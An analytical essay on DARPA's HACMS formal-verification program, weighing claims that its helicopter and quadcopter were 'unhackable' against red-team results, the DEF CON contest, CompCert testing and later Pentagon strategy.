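Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, published in September 2016, was probably the most influential article, and DARPA later reused its wording. It opens with the root-access test of summer 2015 and describes "key parts" of the helicopter's computer system as unhackable with existing technology.

That wording is fairly careful, and the article includes two warnings from researchers at Microsoft. Jeannette Wing said it would be "ridiculous" to claim that an entire system was correct down to the circuits. Bryan Parno explained how a program can be proved to meet its specification and still be the wrong program. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. Given 7, 3, 5, the program should return 3, 5, 7. But a program that returned 1, 2 would also meet the specification,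 which doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

The article does not mention that the rules excluded jamming and attacks on hardware. It could not have covered the Red Team's final findings, which came out the following year. WIRED reprinted it under a new headline, *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code*, and the word "perfect" goes well beyond what Wing had said.

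The program managers gave a fuller account in a 2017 paper. Fisher and colleagues limit the paper to security problems caused by programming errors, and they name other sources of trouble, including weak passwords, bad configuration and untrustworthy users. They state their threat model and their assumption that the hardware works. They also warn that a proof applies only if its assumptions hold, and that its guarantee may be weaker than the user needs.

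Their paper describes the successful demonstration at the end of Phase 3, in which the helicopter withstood a malicious camera. It omits the important results of that phase's assessment, in which the Red Team found the remaining faults and one of the aircraft crossed its geofence.

In 2018 the text accompanying Fisher's video for Big Think gave "Now there is" as the answer to whether there was anything hackers couldn't hack. It also quoted her more modest explanation that a thin layer of verified code keeps the unverified software above it from disrupting the whole system.

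### The open invitation at DEF CON

In August 2021 DARPA took the SMACCMcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Ray Richards, a former manager of the program, said that nobody took it over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. He also said it was the first time DARPA had invited anyone who wanted to try.

The event's program, Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, gives the rules. The quadcopter was switched on but could not fly. Participants received WiFi access to an isolated virtual machine on its mission computer and could do as they liked inside it. They had to break out and read or change the encryption keys protecting the aircraft's telemetry, the data it sends to the ground. Crashing the camera software did not count as a win, and operators could have restarted the software from the ground if the aircraft had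 been flying.

The exhibition was open from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. on two days, so participants had at most 12 hours with the quadcopter, while the Red Team had six weeks. Participants could have prepared beforehand, because the SMACCMcopter's code had been public for years. Neither the magazine nor the seL4 developers' announcement says how many people tried or how skilled they were.

The task also had the participants attack the best-protected part of the aircraft. To reach the keys from the virtual machine, they would have needed a flaw in seL4's isolation, in its configuration or in the software at the other end of a permitted channel. Replaying a radio message would not have won the contest, and nobody could test the geofence because the aircraft stayed on the table.

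Gernot Heiser announced that seL4 had "predictably" defeated the hackers "comprehensively". "Predictably" is fair, since anyone who accepted the kernel's proof would have expected this result. Doubters would have learned little from two afternoons of attempts by an unknown number of people.

### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

In December 2023, DARPA named HACMS its "10 Year Game Changer," an honor for the program that looks most influential a decade later. DARPA made its most sweeping claims about the program in April 2025, in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, which urges the armed forces to adopt formal methods. The document recounts the failed attacks on Boeing's helicopter and adds that "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked."

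DARPA identifies no attempt to hack the helicopter after the program ended. The later public contest used the quadcopter, and during the program only people connected to Boeing could work on the helicopter. Eight years without a successful attack is not strong evidence of the helicopter's security, because there is no sign that many capable people were trying.

Some of the document's details also conflict with the builders' accounts. DARPA writes that the Red Team repeated its original remote takeover attempt while two test pilots were at the controls. The builders describe one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls, and attacks by malicious software already aboard.

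Other passages in DARPA's version closely follow Quanta Magazine's article but drop its caveats, including Wing's warning about whole systems. Both texts explain that an entire program can be checked with the certainty of a mathematical theorem. In DARPA's version, this comes shortly after the statement that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods". Much of that code was in Ivory, which provides a far weaker guarantee.

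Quanta Magazine reported in 2016 that DARPA was applying the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks, and that each success "emboldens the next". By 2025 the claim was that DARPA had "successfully applied" them to both and that each project had "validated" the approach. The ground teams rebuilt a large military truck, but Fisher and colleagues list satellites among a set of transition studies. Each study produced a report on technologies that might help, and only some included a trial, on part of a system.

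The table compares the main accounts.

| Account | Main claim | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine, 2016 | "Key parts" of the helicopter's computer system were unhackable | Researchers do not claim to prove entire systems correct |
| Fisher and colleagues, 2017 | The Red Team failed, even with root access to one partition | No physical access; hardware assumed correct; jamming still possible; proofs depend on assumptions |
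| Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021 | The quadcopter's software was unhackable | Attackers could still break into the camera software; the aircraft could not fly |
| DARPA, 2025 | The helicopter has "yet to be successfully hacked" | None of the exclusions from the tests |

None of these accounts mentions the faults in Draper Laboratory's final report, although only Quanta Magazine's article came out before it.

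The drawbacks of formal methods that DARPA lists all concern the cost and difficulty of adopting them, such as the need for expertise, training time and rough tools. DARPA does not list the possibility that a specification is wrong. On the accompanying web page, it goes further and says that HACMS made quadcopters, helicopters and cars "inherently secure against cyber threats".

### Did the proofs make the difference?

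DARPA writes that "nothing works better than formal methods" for hardening software against attack. The exercises cannot support that claim, because they did not compare formal methods with anything else.

The rebuilt quadcopter differed from the original in much more than its proofs. It also had encryption, authentication, a flooding detector, a new processor, slightly fewer features and, from the second phase, partitions. To measure what the proofs contributed, DARPA would have needed another quadcopter with all the same changes but an ordinary kernel and carefully written ordinary code. If the Red Team had broken into that one and not the SMACCMcopter, the proofs would have explained the difference. The program had no such vehicle. Its side-by-side demonstrations do not isolate the effect of the proofs either, because the aircraft that resisted attack had partitions and the one that failed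 did not.

The lack of a comparison matters most for the first round, because ordinary authentication would probably have stopped the original hijacking.

It matters less for the root-access test. Partitioning is a standard security measure that can be used without a proof, but partitions are only as secure as the kernel that enforces them. An attacker with root access can send that kernel any sequence of requests, and a single mishandled request may be enough to let the attacker out of the partition. The proof covers every possible sequence, of which testers can try only a tiny fraction. This is a good reason to trust seL4's partitions, and it does not depend on the Red Team exercise.

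Fisher made a similar point to Quanta Magazine. She said her team had proved that the attackers could not leave the partition, so their failure to do so was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check".

The Red Team's test was useful because the theorem depends on assumptions about the hardware, the permissions and the software at the other end of each channel, and the helicopter's version of seL4 lacked the full proof. The Red Team's failure is some evidence that all of these parts worked correctly, and no proof about the kernel's code could have provided that evidence.

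How much the team's failure to find a flaw proves depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed. The team would almost certainly have found flaws like those in the original helicopter, since the same attackers had needed only an hour to exploit them. They could more easily have missed a subtle flaw. Suppose the team had a one-in-five chance of finding such a flaw in any six-week search. If two searches were independent, the team would miss it both times 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). But the same people did the searching, so they may well have overlooked the same things each time.

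Defenders of the result reply that the red team was stronger than real attackers because it had the source code and root access to a partition. Quanta Magazine says this was more access than real attackers could ever expect. The reply is strong on secrecy, because a system that resists people who know everything about it does not depend on its design staying secret. But a hostile government could spend years on an attack instead of six weeks, and it could also jam the radio, tamper with the hardware or steal an operator's identity.

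In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), Amorim, Taylor and colleagues examine what an attacker could do with a stolen identity. They credit HACMS with showing that isolation protects a drone from faults in its unverified software. But they point out that isolation does not protect against harmful commands that are authentic and well formed, which they call stealthy attacks.

One example is PX4, a widely used autopilot whose control settings can be changed from the ground station. One setting limits how fast the aircraft may pitch its nose up or down. The default limit is 220 degrees per second, and PX4 accepts values up to 1,800. Earlier researchers had found that when two related settings were high, a pitch rate of 221 was enough to crash the drone. An attacker at the ground station could therefore crash it with a series of commands that PX4 accepts as valid.

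These attacks affect other autopilots, and Amorim and colleagues did not try them on the SMACCMcopter. The Air Team had considered the problem and decided that an authorized user may give any order. To address it, Amorim and colleagues keep the seL4 partitions of the HACMS design and add a monitor that checks each command against a set of rules before the autopilot receives it. The monitor would block, for example, a command to open the parachute while the drone is climbing.

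The repairs between phases are another reason not to give the proofs all the credit, since repeated attack and repair improves almost any software, even without proofs. DARPA acknowledges in its 2025 document that the exercises identified weaknesses the teams could fix before deployment. The final vehicles are evidence for combining formal methods with several years of professional attacks, so a buyer who pays for the proofs but skips the attacks should not expect the same result.

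### The compiler comparison

The CompCert compiler provides better evidence about what proofs contribute, because researchers tested it the same way as unverified compilers. John Regehr's tool Csmith generates random C programs to find compilers that crash or translate them wrongly.

CompCert has a front end that reads the program, a middle stage that transforms and improves it, and a back end that produces the processor's instructions. Regehr's team found bugs only in the unverified part of CompCert's front end and in its hardware model. Fisher and colleagues quote the team's report that about six years of processor time spent on testing had revealed no middle-stage bugs in CompCert, though the team had found such bugs in every other compiler it tested.

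This comparison has two strengths that the vehicle tests lacked. First, it includes similar compilers that had no proof and were tested with the same search. Second, the faults found in CompCert were outside the parts that had been proved, which would be unlikely if the proof had made no difference. CompCert's developers later fixed the front end and verified it too.

The comparison is imperfect, though. CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than its rivals, and a simpler compiler has fewer places for bugs. Fisher and colleagues report that code compiled by CompCert ran 12 percent slower than code compiled by the popular compiler GCC at its second optimization level. Random programs also pose a different challenge from an intelligent attacker, who would look for weak assumptions.

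The Red Team's final findings on the vehicles were similar. The remaining faults were not of the kinds that Ivory and seL4 are supposed to rule out, which supports the view that proofs remove the kinds of errors they cover and leave attackers to look for other kinds. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from CompCert, because the Red Team did not search a matching set of unverified components and its detailed reports are not public.

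### From the experiment to a Pentagon strategy

Some of the follow-on programs DARPA has funded address gaps in HACMS. One gap was that the tool that turned a model of the aircraft into running software was largely unverified. In the later Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program, a tool called HAMR translates a model into code for seL4, Linux or a virtual machine. According to Cofer (2022), HAMR ensures that what engineers establish about the model also holds for the deployed software.

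The PROVERS program is developing tools to guide engineers who are not experts in formal methods, the people most likely to misunderstand what a proof covers. For PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins, ran its existing drone mission software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. Boeing had taken the same first step with its helicopter in 2014.

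The quadcopter's own autopilot had less success. Amorim and colleagues note that it never came into wide use, despite its guarantees.

DARPA's ambitions have since grown. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues advised developers not to verify existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. They thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully verify all software. In its 2025 document, DARPA says its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all existing and future military systems. The agency has now developed tools for existing code, but the HACMS exercises tested vehicles after engineers had largely rewritten their critical software. The exercises also provide little evidence about drones that steer by machine learning. Quanta Magazine noted in 2016 that it was far from obvious how to write a formal specification for such software.

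In June 2025 DARPA announced an accelerator program to encourage companies to adopt formal methods, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee then ordered a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production across the department. In its report on the 2026 defense bill, the committee wrote that formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities", a phrase that also appears in DARPA's document.

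In *Provable Security* (May 2026), Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, described the emerging strategy. His proposal is more careful than the committee's wording. It has five levels of assurance, so a program can start with less demanding methods and add stronger ones where it needs them. The third level requires a certificate of memory safety, which is roughly what Ivory provided. The fifth requires proof that the code does what its specification says and is secure against a "well-defined" threat model. A contractor using this scale could not easily pass off memory-safe code as code proven to behave correctly.

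Shull reports more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's technology to military acquisition programs, and a 2025 assessment that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. Pilot projects will collect further data until 2028. The next steps he lists include measures of how well formal methods work, and at what cost, "relative to alternative security approaches", a comparison that HACMS never made.
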